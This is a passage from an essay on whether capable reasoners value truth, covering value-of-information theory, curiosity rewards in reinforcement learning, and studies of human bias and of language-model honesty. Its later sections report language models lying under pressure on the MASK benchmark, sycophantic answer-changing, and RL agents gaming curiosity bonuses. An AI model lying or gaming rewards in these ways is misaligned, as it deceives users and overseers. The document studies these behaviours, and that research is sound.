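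Defenders of the orthogonality thesis reply that anyone who argues this way is claiming to know a better policy for making paperclips than the paperclip maker does. If following up odd effects leads to more clips in the long run, that is a fact about making clips, and the maker can learn it from the same history that the objector cites, without foreseeing which effect will matter. Suppose that studying an odd effect uses up one clip, and that one effect in a hundred leads to a machine that makes 500 extra clips. Each study then returns five clips on average, so the maker will study thousands of odd effects without finding any of them interesting. Similarly, if a billionaire paid people a fortune for every paperclip, they would soon fund physics laboratories, even if they cared little about physics.

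The objector faces a dilemma. If open-ended research leads to more clips overall, the maker already has a reason to do it. If it doesn't, a curious rival will make fewer clips because of its curiosity.

The reply depends on the strong assumption that the maker can judge the returns on open-ended research at least as well as the objector can. I supplied the figures of one in a hundred and 500 clips, but a real agent would have to estimate them. It would need sensible probabilities for discoveries that nobody has yet imagined, and it would have to keep to its policy after ninety failures in a row. An agent could run mines superbly and still lack these abilities. The objection may well be right about that agent, and about any reasoner that can't estimate the value of information. But the orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, so a single possible agent with good judgment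 and no curiosity is enough to support it.

### When free evidence does harm

Even an ideal reasoner may sometimes prefer not to know, because Good's conditions don't always hold. In the simplest case, the evidence isn't free. If the perfect survey uses up 25 clips, the maker's expected yield falls to 55, and it does better to run the mill without looking. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, counts evidence as free only if neither gathering it nor what it reveals affects how good any outcome would be. Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A plot summary would cost her no money, but it would spoil the novel, so she is better off choosing without it. Delay can also be a drawback. Skyrms points out that if there were always one more free observation to make and the decision could always wait, an agent that never turned down evidence would never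 act.

Other agents may react to what one knows, or just to the fact that one has looked. Suppose the mill's 60 clips depend on a wire supplier who hears about the survey. Knowing that the maker will desert him if it finds ore, he now offers only enough wire for ten clips. The maker will end up with either 100 clips or ten, an average of 55, when it could have had 60 by not looking. An agent that valued the knowledge at more than five clips would look anyway. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) traces such failures to games in which an agent's own acts change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. Bostrom likewise includes the assumption that agents are not transparent to one another in his list of the standard model's idealizations.

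Evidential decision theorists can also have reason to refuse knowledge when a predictor is involved. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that you would also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how good a sign it is, so they take only the opaque box. Skyrms supposes that the predictor first offers you a peek inside the opaque box, and that her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. Evidential decision theorists will refuse because they know that after peeking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, which would be a sign that the opaque box is empty.

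Skyrms argues that Good's theorem still holds in causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they bring about. Schwarz disagrees. In one of his counterexamples, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she foresaw that you would look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she foresaw that you wouldn't. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do look, you will conclude that she foresaw it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by your present estimate.

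Good's proof also requires the agent's probabilities to be consistent. Imagine a maker that contradicts itself by giving ore a 90% chance but giving a perfect survey only an even chance of finding any. It values the mine at 90 clips now and the option of surveying first at 80, so it will turn down a free and perfect survey. An agent may also expect its future probabilities to be unreliable. Skyrms's example is Ulysses, who knows that the sirens' song will make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous. He is right to arrange not to hear it, or at least to be unable to act on it.

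Ye cites several papers in which agents without exact probabilities do better to avoid free evidence. Suppose a cautious maker has no idea whether there is ore. It treats every probability from 0 to 1 as possible, and judges each option by the least favourable one. It can have 60 clips for certain or bet on a fair coin that pays 140 for heads and nothing for tails, and it prefers the bet, which is worth 70. Then a friend who has seen both the coin and the ground offers to say whether they match, meaning heads with ore or tails without. If they match, the chance of heads becomes the chance of ore, and if they don't, it becomes the chance of no ore. Either chance could be as low as 0, so the maker would refuse the bet and take 60 clips whatever the friend said, and by its own present estimate it does better not to ask.

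Finally, Good assumed that rational agents maximise expected utility, and Lara Buchak thinks they may be more cautious than that. Campbell-Moore and Salow explain her theory in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019). You value an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of your chance of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, an even chance of an extra $10 adds $2.50 instead of $5.

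They give an example with a hundred lottery tickets. The safe option pays $1,000 whichever ticket you hold. The risky option pays nothing for ticket 1, $2,000 for tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 for the rest. Someone who squares probabilities in this way, and for whom each dollar is worth the same, values the risky option at 1,000 × 0.99² + 1,000 × 0.10² = $990.10, so she chooses the safe one. Suppose she could first learn whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the risky option is worth 2,000 × (10/11)², or about $1,653, and she will switch to it. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Looking first therefore pays the same on every ticket as taking the risky option. Before looking, she thinks that option is worse than the safe one, so she would rather not know.

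Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, explains such cases by the risk of misleading evidence, which can lead someone to a worse choice than she would have made without it. For agents who maximise expected utility, the likely gains always make up for this risk, but for cautious agents they may not. Ye proposes that the agent be resolute, sticking to whichever available plan looked best before it had the evidence. A resolute ticket-holder could look at her ticket and still take the safe $1,000. More evidence only gives such an agent more plans to choose from, so the agent never has reason to avoid evidence.

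Love of truth wouldn't necessarily lead a cautious person to gather evidence. Buchak suggested that avoiding evidence might still be a fault in someone seeking the truth, even when it serves her practical goals. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, even a cautious agent that cares only about the accuracy of its beliefs may do better to avoid some free evidence, because that evidence might make its beliefs less accurate. They leave open whether to accept this conclusion or to reject that kind of caution as irrational.

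## Why limited reasoners may need built-in curiosity

Unlike the agent in Good's theorem, an agent that can't estimate what information is worth may turn down a geological survey that would have led to more paperclips overall. It won't notice the mistake, however much it wants paperclips. Its builder might therefore do better to make it curious, even if she wants only paperclips and has no interest in geology.

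Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked this idea out in detail. In this branch of artificial intelligence, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical reward. Designers usually reward the agent for exactly what they want it to achieve, such as one point for each worm that a simulated bird eats. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set out an alternative. They separate the designer's measure of success, which they call fitness, from the reward that the agent tries to collect. The best reward is whichever *r* gives the highest value of

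E[*F*(*h*ᵣ)]

where *h*ᵣ is the life the agent leads while it pursues *r*, *F*(*h*ᵣ) is the fitness of that life, and the average E covers all the environments the agent might face. Finding this reward is the optimal reward problem. Fitness itself is one of the candidates, so the best reward never does worse than rewarding the agent directly for fitness, and it may do better.

One of their experiments puts an agent in a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of its corners. A closed box normally contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one penalized hunger less at the moment a box came open, so the agent kept opening boxes while they were empty and had already learned where to go when the food arrived. An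 agent rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near one box. Some other rewards made the agent open boxes even more often, but then it didn't stop to eat.

### A bird that can't see the worm

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that such rewards help because the agent is limited. Their simulated bird lives in a small grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird sees the worm only when they are on the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked. It learns from experience what its moves lead to and plans accordingly.

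The researchers compared four birds, averaging over 200 runs of 200,000 steps each:

| Bird | Worms per step | Roughly one worm every |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for food only | 0.0000086 | 116,000 steps |
| Random moves | 0.0060 | 167 steps |
| Reward for food and novelty | 0.0745 | 13 steps |
| Free of the limit | 0.1153 | 9 steps |

The bird that wants only food does far worse than one that moves at random. It treats what it can see as the whole situation, so it expects food wherever it has found food before. It gets stuck because the next worm never appears where it has just eaten. The novelty reward for a move is 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last made that move from that square. This reward makes the bird patrol the corridors. The best mixture of the two rewards the researchers found gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. The bird in the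 last row needs no novelty reward because it keeps track of the corridors it has checked.

In another experiment the bird can always see the worm but can plan only a certain number of moves ahead. From the worst starting point, it needs to look eight moves ahead to see that a route ends in food. The researchers found the best reward separately for each planning depth from zero to nine. A bird that doesn't plan at all moves at random whatever its reward, so a novelty reward can't help it. At depths between zero and eight, a novelty reward helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as two extra moves of planning. Once the bird could look eight moves ahead, the novelty reward no longer helped, because wanting only food already produced the best behaviour.

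Sorg and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that this holds generally, and that an agent without limits gains nothing from having a goal other than its designer's. Their statement of the conjecture seems to compare the wrong pair of agents, but their reason is clear enough: an agent without limits can already do as well as possible by pursuing the designer's goal. Singh and colleagues quote a stronger claim by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, that an animal with a full understanding of how the world works would do strictly better, in evolutionary terms, if it wanted only descendants than if it also put weight on food and sex.

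Even if the conjecture is true, it may not describe any reasoner that will ever exist. Planning eight moves ahead was enough in the grid because it has only nine squares, but nobody can plan all of physics research in advance. So a reasoner could be far more capable than any human and still have limits that built-in curiosity would help with.

But some limits make an aversion to what one doesn't understand more useful than curiosity. In a third experiment, the grid contains a dark room of two squares that the bird can't tell apart, so its model of the room is always wrong. A bird rewarded only for food keeps walking in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward gave a small bonus for rarely tried moves and a large penalty for being where the bird's predictions kept failing. With that reward, the bird took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step,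 compared with 0.0138 for the food-only bird.

### The noisy television

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, explain why bonuses like these work and when they fail. They treat what an agent has learned as part of its situation. Write *V*(*s*, *h*) for how much reward an ideal agent can expect when it is in position *s* with the experience *h*, and *h*₀ for its experience at the start. Then:

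*V*(*s*, *h*) = [*V*(*s*, *h*) − *V*(*s*, *h*₀)] + *V*(*s*, *h*₀)

The part in brackets is their value of information, which is how much the agent's experience changes its prospects. The other part is the value of that position to an agent that has learned nothing. Exploring an empty part of a maze gives the agent valuable information because it can then stop searching there, while watching television gives it none if nothing on it could improve the agent's prospects.

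An ideal agent considers the value of exploring when it plans. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed worth 21 points each time it eats. It would lose 5 points by crawling to a nearby bush, which has a one in ten chance of being better. The caterpillar should go and look if it cares enough about the future. An impatient caterpillar should stay on the weed, and never finding out about the bush would not make it a worse reasoner.

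Most learning algorithms don't plan through their own learning in this way. They estimate how much reward an action will bring and leave out what the action would teach them. A curiosity bonus corrects this by adding reward for what they would learn. In the earlier example of the mill and the mine, a perfect survey was worth 20 clips to the paperclip maker. A maker that couldn't work this out would still behave correctly if it received a bonus of 20 clips for the survey. But the right bonus depends on the case. If the mine could never beat the mill, the bonus should be zero, and a maker with a fixed bonus of 20 clips would keep buying useless surveys.

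The best-known failure of this kind is the noisy television. Suppose an agent earns a bonus whenever it sees something it failed to predict. Surprises usually show that there is something to learn, but a television that changes channels at random surprises the agent with every new picture. The agent can stay there indefinitely, collecting the bonus and learning nothing. The reverse bonus, for seeing what it predicted, can leave an agent staring at a blank wall. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, players have to survive a long series of hazards before they score. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025), agents with a standard curiosity bonus tend to seek out risky situations in the game, a habit that researchers call "dancing with skulls".

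One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s, is to reward progress in prediction instead of surprise. Random pictures then stop earning reward, because the agent never gets better at predicting them. But it is surprisingly difficult to write down a reward for learning that always favours the most informative option. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring once after an unknown delay or may never ring. The machine also has a display that responds to the agent's buttons with random digits and colours. At the start, the agent chooses either to keep this display or to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display goes dark. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it has nothing to learn from it.

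Viteri and colleagues proved that several standard rewards still favour the display. An agent that earns more for rarely seen observations, or for surprising ones, will always choose the display if the run is long enough. A reward for having influence over what one sees also favours it, because the buttons change the digits. Some rewards for changes of belief fail in a different way, because an agent can earn more by learning in stages than by learning everything at once.

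All these agents have what engineers call curiosity, but each seeks something that only usually accompanies learning, such as surprise or variety. They resemble a person who memorizes café menus to acquire true beliefs. Pritchard would say that this person has a crude desire for truth, but the agent in front of the television lacks even a crude desire for truth.

### Bonuses that work like loans

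A designer may want the help that a bonus gives without the risk that the agent will end up pursuing the bonus. Andrew Ng and colleagues found a way to do this in 1999, and Lidayan and colleagues extended it to everything an agent has learned. The designer chooses a potential φ, a number that measures how promising the agent's history *h* is. The bonus at step *t* is:

*F* = γφ(*h*ₜ) − φ(*h*ₜ₋₁)

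Here γ is the agent's discount factor, a number below 1 by which it multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. When we add up the discounted bonuses over *T* steps, the φ terms in between cancel, leaving γᵀφ(*h*_T) − φ(*h*₀). If φ is bounded, the first term approaches zero as *T* grows. The second term is fixed before the agent acts, so the agent can't increase its long-run total by chasing the bonus.

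Lidayan and colleagues tested such a bonus on an agent with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. Their φ is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and γ is 0.9. If the agent has tried *n* levers, pulling a new one gives a bonus of 0.9(*n* + 1) − *n*, while repeating an old one gives 0.9*n* − *n*. The new lever therefore gives 0.9 more immediately. But it also permanently raises φ by one, which lowers every later bonus by 0.1, and the discounted sum of those losses is exactly 0.9. A perfect planner would account for the later losses and ignore the bonus, while a short-sighted learner responds to the immediate gain and tries more levers. In the experiment, the agent with this bonus tried more levers than an agent without one and still settled on the lever that gave the reward. An agent with an ordinary bonus for varied behaviour kept leaving the right lever to pull others.

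They proved two theorems about bonuses of this form. First, if the bonus is a difference of potentials, whatever whole way of learning and acting is best for an agent with the bonus is also best without it, and no other form of bonus guarantees this in every case. The second theorem is about the behaviour an agent settles into after training. If the potential never falls during training and stays below some ceiling, the behaviour that looks best with the bonus eventually comes arbitrarily close to being truly the best. For tasks of fixed length, *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the conditions that the bonus uses the same discount as the agent and that the potential is zero at the end.

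The form of the bonus matters in practice. In a driving task called Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. When the researchers gave the agent a bonus for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep receiving the bonus. When they used the greatest distance it had reached so far as the potential, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than it did without a bonus.

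But these guarantees concern the best possible behaviour, which a limited agent may never find. In Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues tested three earlier methods of making bonuses harmless. All three preserved the best behaviour in theory, but none did better than the ordinary, risky curiosity bonus. Their own method, which changes the bonus only when it would alter which action is best, did outperform the ordinary bonus.

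Singh and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to harmless bonuses, that their influence fades as the agent learns. The bird that can't see the worm needs to keep exploring forever, because the worm keeps moving and the bird never acquires a memory. The plan that looks best for getting food under the bird's faulty model leaves it stuck, and a bonus that preserves the best plan would preserve that one too, so the designer of such an agent has to change what it wants.

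### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Researchers now add similar bonuses when they train language models to solve problems or search for evidence. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that agents built on these models mostly just vary their output. To count as curious, they say, a system must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions as it acts, choose actions partly to improve them, and retain what it has learned. They object that many so-called curiosity bonuses measure a property of the model's own text. One, for example, gives a higher reward for answers that the model rates as improbable, so a model could presumably earn it by phrasing an old idea strangely.

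Other designs tie the bonus to the task. *ExTra* (2026) rewards an answer for differing from earlier ones only if it is correct, so the model gains nothing from new mistakes. *CIGPO* (2026) trains agents that read evidence in several steps, and rewards each step by how much it raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the right answer. Over a task, these rewards add up to the difference between the final and initial potentials. But the final potential is never cancelled, so an agent can keep the reward for reading convincing evidence even if it then answers wrongly.

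It isn't clear that language models need curiosity bonuses. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compared ordinary training, which rewarded a model only for the right final answer, with training that added a small bonus for finding a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had found. Ordinary training expanded the model's abilities more. One proposed explanation is that the model already searched in many different ways, with 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem, and so had little to gain from the bonus. But a memory conflict stopped the bonus run after 700 of its 1,000 steps, so the comparison is weak evidence. Amayuelas and colleagues also note that how to weigh such a bonus against the task is an open problem.

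### Whether the agent values novelty for its own sake

Sorg's bird maximizes a sum that counts both food and novelty, and it has no further reason for wanting either. Novelty is therefore a final value for the bird, although it is only a means for the designer. Singh and colleagues think the same is true of animals, with evolution in place of the designer. They see no sharp line between curiosity and the other drives, because eating and sex also only predict reproductive success, though more directly than play does.

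The evidence from animals supports treating curiosity as a final value. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward. Exploring keeps its appeal even when it doesn't lead to food, whereas learned signals of food lose theirs once food stops following them. This suggests that animals don't explore merely because they have learned that it leads to food. Children also begin to explore too soon after birth to have learned that it is useful.

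But the bird's final value is not love of truth. For an agent with this particular limit, curiosity substituted for knowledge of where the worm was. The novelty reward brought the bird thousands of extra worms while its model remained, as Sorg and colleagues put it, "wholly inadequate at predicting the food location". Remembering which corridors it had checked would have given it both truer beliefs and more worms.

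The reward is also less obviously a value in a trained language model. The bird consults its reward every time it plans, whereas a bonus during a language model's training strengthens some habits and weakens others, so the finished model may search widely without wanting novelty. Amayuelas and colleagues propose offering the agent actions that are about equally good for its task, to see whether it prefers the more informative one and whether that preference disappears when researchers remove the curiosity signal. This test resembles the example of the documents that surface after the verdict, except that the strategic lawyer would also choose the more informative action if she thought the information might help her in a later case. A tester would have to make sure that it couldn't.

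Suppose the bird now acquires a perfect memory, while its reward stays the same. By its weights, a move it hasn't made for a long time is worth nearly seven times as much as a worm, so it would go on seeking such moves and pass up worms to make them. The designer would want to remove the novelty reward, but the bird would have no reason of its own to do so, because novelty is most of what it wants. A bird that wanted only worms, and had taken up patrolling because it knew its memory was bad, would stop patrolling as soon as its memory improved. An agent with a loan-like bonus would have nothing to give up, because the bonus never changed what was best for it to do.

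The case for building in curiosity is strongest for agents that don't know their own limits. The bird can't represent that it is forgetful, so it can't adopt a policy to make up for this. A more sophisticated reasoner might know that it tends to undervalue open-ended research and set aside a tenth of its time for it, much as a forgetful person keeps a diary. It would need good judgment to choose the right fraction, but it wouldn't have to value the research for its own sake.

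### Williams on truthfulness

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams gives another reason why something useful may have to be valued for more than its use, and this reason does not depend on anyone being bad at planning. He imagines a small community with a language but little technology. Its members need to pool information because each of them sometimes knows things the others don't. For example, a woman who has climbed the hill knows whether the river is in flood. So the community needs its members to have two dispositions, which Williams calls Accuracy (taking trouble to get things right) and Sincerity (telling others what one really believes).

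Each member would nevertheless do better to benefit from the others' truthfulness without being truthful herself. Suppose there are ten members, and whoever makes an honest report loses 1 point while each of the others gains half a point. If everyone reports honestly, each person gains 4.5 points from the others and loses 1, which leaves 3.5. A member who says nothing while the others report keeps all 4.5. If everyone reasons this way, nobody reports and everyone gets nothing. Punishing liars helps only when somebody can catch them, and the others can't easily check what the woman on the hill saw.

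Williams concludes that truthfulness serves the community only if its members regard it as good in itself, not merely as a useful policy. He thinks this value is real rather than a convenient illusion, because something has intrinsic value if people need to treat it as intrinsically good to meet basic human needs, and if they can make sense of doing so in light of their other values. A truthful person can learn this explanation and go on being truthful without confusion. The bird's designer, by contrast, needs only the bird's behaviour, whether or not the bird could make sense of what it wants.

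Williams's argument still applies to clever people, because ten brilliant planners would face the same temptation as ten dull ones and might see more chances to give in to it. But the argument shows what the community needs from its members, which may differ from what is best for any one of them. If the others can't see her motives, the strategic lawyer does best by appearing truthful and lying when it is safe. She has a reason to be sincerely truthful only if people would see through the pretence and stop trusting her. That makes sincerity most useful to people who are bad at pretending, unless the others are good enough at reading motives to see through anyone. The argument also doesn't apply to a solitary reasoner, such as a paperclip maker with no one to cooperate with.

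Even among people who depend on each other, it supports only part of the love of truth. The woman on the hill has to care about judging the state of the river correctly and reporting it honestly, but she doesn't have to wonder what lies beyond the next hill unless someone is going there.

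## Whether able people and capable language models care more about truth

Built-in curiosity helps some limited reasoners, so we might expect the ablest people and machines to care more about truth than others do. Psychologists have long compared people's abilities with their habits of thought, and AI researchers now compare how much language models know with how honestly they answer. Neither kind of study could prove that a capable reasoner must love truth, because a correlation only shows what is usual in the sample. A single capable reasoner who did not love truth would refute the claim.

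It is hard to be sure that a capable reasoner doesn't care about truth for its own sake. A lawyer who wants the truth only for strategic reasons behaves like a curious colleague as long as the truth is useful to her, so a good test has to make the truth useless or unwelcome. Dishonesty doesn't prove indifference to truth either, since a collector who lies about a manuscript to get it cheaply may badly want to know who wrote it.

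### Ability and bias towards one's own side

Most people judge evidence more favorably when it supports what they already think. If able people cared more about truth, we would expect them to do this less. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed research on this "myside bias" in 2013 and concluded that its size has very little to do with intelligence. In one of Stanovich and West's experiments, American students read about a car that was far more likely than an ordinary family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. The students were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than a dangerous American car from German ones. Those with high test scores were about as biased as the rest.

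Dan Kahan and colleagues reported something more surprising, that on political questions the people who are best with numbers are the most biased. They showed participants a table of invented results and asked what it meant. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example with these figures:

| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|
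| With gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and in 84% of those without it, so the cities with gun control did better. A hasty reader compares only the number of cities where crime rose, 223 with gun control and 107 without, and concludes that gun control increases crime. Kahan's more numerate participants answered correctly more often when the table was about a skin cream or when the right answer suited their politics, but their advantage disappeared when the right answer was unwelcome. Kahan's explanation, which he called motivated numeracy, was that able people use their ability to defend their own side.

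Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce this. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), Ballarini and Sloman found that people favoured their own side, but did not find that numerate people did so more. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand cite five other failures, three mixed results and one success, in Australia. Kahan had objected that small, unrepresentative samples could miss the effect, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people, twice as many as in the original study, from a panel that represents the US population. They used the original figures for gun control and four other topics, including health care and immigration.

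Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate participants were also more accurate, and their advantage was almost the same for welcome answers (a coefficient of 0.111) as for unwelcome ones (0.110). Among participants who saw the gun-control table, political bias was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half, which is the opposite of what Kahan found. But that difference could easily be chance, and no topic showed a significant effect in either direction.

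On this evidence, numerate people read tables better than others do but are just as likely to accept an answer because they like it. The bias needn't involve dishonesty. Someone who dislikes her first answer has a reason to check it, while someone who likes it may stop there, as Kelly's rational believer stops investigating once the evidence suits him. A lover of truth would check welcome answers too, and numerate people don't seem more inclined to do that than other people.

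Enjoying hard thinking doesn't seem to reduce bias either. In the first study of *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024), people who said they enjoyed it favoured their own side as much as others did. The results were inconclusive on whether numeracy affected this bias, although numerate people were better at telling two invented studies apart.

Some evidence still supports Kahan's view. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* reports that people who know more are more divided along cultural lines in their concern about immigration. But this finding is about opinions, and knowledgeable people could come to disagree more without reasoning worse. For example, they might read more from their own side or rely more on what they already believe.

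### What the questionnaires record

Psychologists also use questionnaires to study people's habits of thought. Some measure need for cognition, which is how much people enjoy hard thinking, and others measure actively open-minded thinking, which includes whether people approve of considering evidence against their own views. Able people tend to score somewhat higher on such traits. Jeromy Anglim and colleagues (2022) combined data on more than 160,000 people and found a correlation of 0.20 between intelligence and openness, a personality trait that includes an interest in ideas. The correlation was stronger for the parts of openness that concern intellectual engagement. A correlation of 0.20 means that differences in one trait account for about 4% of the differences in the other, so many very able people must have little interest in ideas, while many people of modest ability are curious.

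Intellectual humility has similar links to knowledge. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* compares people's humility scores with their answers on a test that asks how familiar they are with various things, some of which don't exist. The humility scale's measures of open-mindedness and engagement with ideas were the most closely related to telling real items from invented ones. People who scored high on open-mindedness were also less likely to claim knowledge they didn't have.

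Forecasting is a better test of reasoning because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 world events over two years. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy, as did training in probability, working in teams, and how often people updated their forecasts. So open-minded habits were useful in addition to ability. But people who updated often may have wanted to understand the world or to win the tournament, and the imaginary forecaster that cares only about its score would have done very well.

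None of these questionnaires can distinguish the two motives. According to *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, researchers measure need for cognition by self-report, whereas numeracy tests set problems that have right answers. The strategic lawyer could truthfully report that she enjoys difficult problems and always considers the other side's evidence. One humility scale, which *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale* describes, measures whether people want to overcome their intellectual limitations, but a scholar could want that out of ambition. To find out whether able people value truth for its own sake, an experimenter would have to offer people answers they could never use, charge a little for each, and see whether abler people bought more.

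The questionnaires may not even measure how people behave. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, observers rated how humbly people behaved in a group discussion. Their ratings had almost no correlation with any of the four parts of a standard humility questionnaire (−0.07 to 0.05). A discussion is only one occasion, and observers may miss humility that doesn't show, but a questionnaire that captured a real habit should have correlated more strongly with the ratings.

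The scores can also change quickly. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, gave 400 people a six-item humility questionnaire before and after a conversation with a language model. Among people who talked about something unrelated, scores stayed stable relative to each other, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two tests. People whose conversation taught them what intellectual humility is and asked them to apply it gained 0.19 points more than that group on a seven-point scale, and the difference was still there two weeks later. The conversation may have made them humbler or taught them which answers a humble person gives. It presumably didn't change their reasoning ability, so humility scores can rise without an increase in ability.

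### What a language model knows and what it asserts

A language model that gives a false answer may not know the right one, or it may know it and assert something else. Many tests of truthfulness don't distinguish these cases. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents one that does. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact that people can check, such as the poverty rate in the United States in 2020. The researchers ask the model a neutral question about the fact three times, and add two related questions if the answer is yes or no. If the model answers consistently, they treat its answer as its belief. Separately, they give the model a task that tempts it to say something false, such as writing a press statement or a grant proposal. If it then contradicts its belief, they count this as a lie.

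Most models lied often. Among ten leading models, the rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. To check that these were lies, the researchers sent GPT-4o a follow-up message that removed the pressure and asked whether its previous answer had been honest. Its replies agreed with the researchers' classification 83.6% of the time.

Ren and colleagues then ranked 27 models by the amount of computation used to train them. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest. The rank correlation with computation was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, where 1 means that two rankings are the same and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

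Part of the second figure may come from how the researchers scored honesty. They counted a model as lying only if it had a consistent belief to contradict, and larger models had consistent beliefs more often. Suppose two models each contradict half of their consistent beliefs under pressure. If the small model has such a belief in 60% of cases and the large one in 90%, they will lie in 30% and 45% of cases, and the small model will look more honest only because it has fewer consistent beliefs. When they announced *The MASK Benchmark* on the Alignment Forum, the researchers reported that other ways of scoring gave slightly weaker correlations that were still negative. They were confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

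Later models complicate this picture. In the September 2025 version of Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 95% and an early release of Gemini 2.5 Pro about 56%. These scores are the share of cases in which a model didn't lie, so they include evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief, which together make up 25% to 35% of each model's cases. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore probably told the truth openly in about 60% to 70% of cases.

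An informal forum post, *Smarter models lie less*, compares the leaderboard with general tests of ability. Honesty had a correlation of 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1 (a set of abstract puzzles), 0.47 with LiveBench, and 0.15 with Humanity's Last Exam, where the confidence interval included zero. The correlation with computation, by contrast, was negative. The samples are small and contain different models, and a model's test scores depend on more than the size of its training run.

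In *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a researcher reports running the test on seven newer models. Most still fit the old pattern, but two were much more honest than it predicted and were also among the most accurate. The researcher was saving the names and figures for a later post, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the leaderboard. Accuracy has risen fairly steadily with capability, while honesty has risen a lot in some models and little in others.

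According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), models of similar size and accuracy can differ widely in honesty. How developers train their models probably explains much of this difference. Ren and colleagues also found that instructing a small model, Llama-2-7B, to be honest raised its honesty score by 12.2% without teaching it any new facts.

Time to reason may matter too. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, your manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting him means losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once, and more often when they reasoned first. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

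Yuan and colleagues doubt that the models had thought of good arguments for honesty. They asked another model to predict each decision from the reasoning that came before it. It was right about 97% of the time for honest decisions but about 53% of the time for deceptive ones, which is no better than guessing. Rewording the question, running the model again or adding random noise to its internal calculations often turned a deceptive answer into an honest one, but seldom the reverse. The researchers suggest that honesty is the more stable default and that reasoning gives a model time to return to it. Such a default is useful, but it doesn't mean that a model has a reason for being honest, let alone that it loves truth.

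### Telling people what they want to hear

A model may also defer to what its user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues found in early tests that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which Philippe Laban and colleagues asked ten models "are you sure?" after they answered. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, though the question gave them no new evidence.

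Changing an answer isn't always a fault, because an open-minded thinker reconsiders when somebody doubts her. SycEval, a test described in *PARROT* (2025), separates changes that correct an answer from changes that make it wrong. Models gave way to the user's objections in about 58% of cases, but most of those changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Different tests of sycophancy agree poorly with each other, with correlations below 0.3, so "sycophancy" may cover several habits that change separately as models improve.

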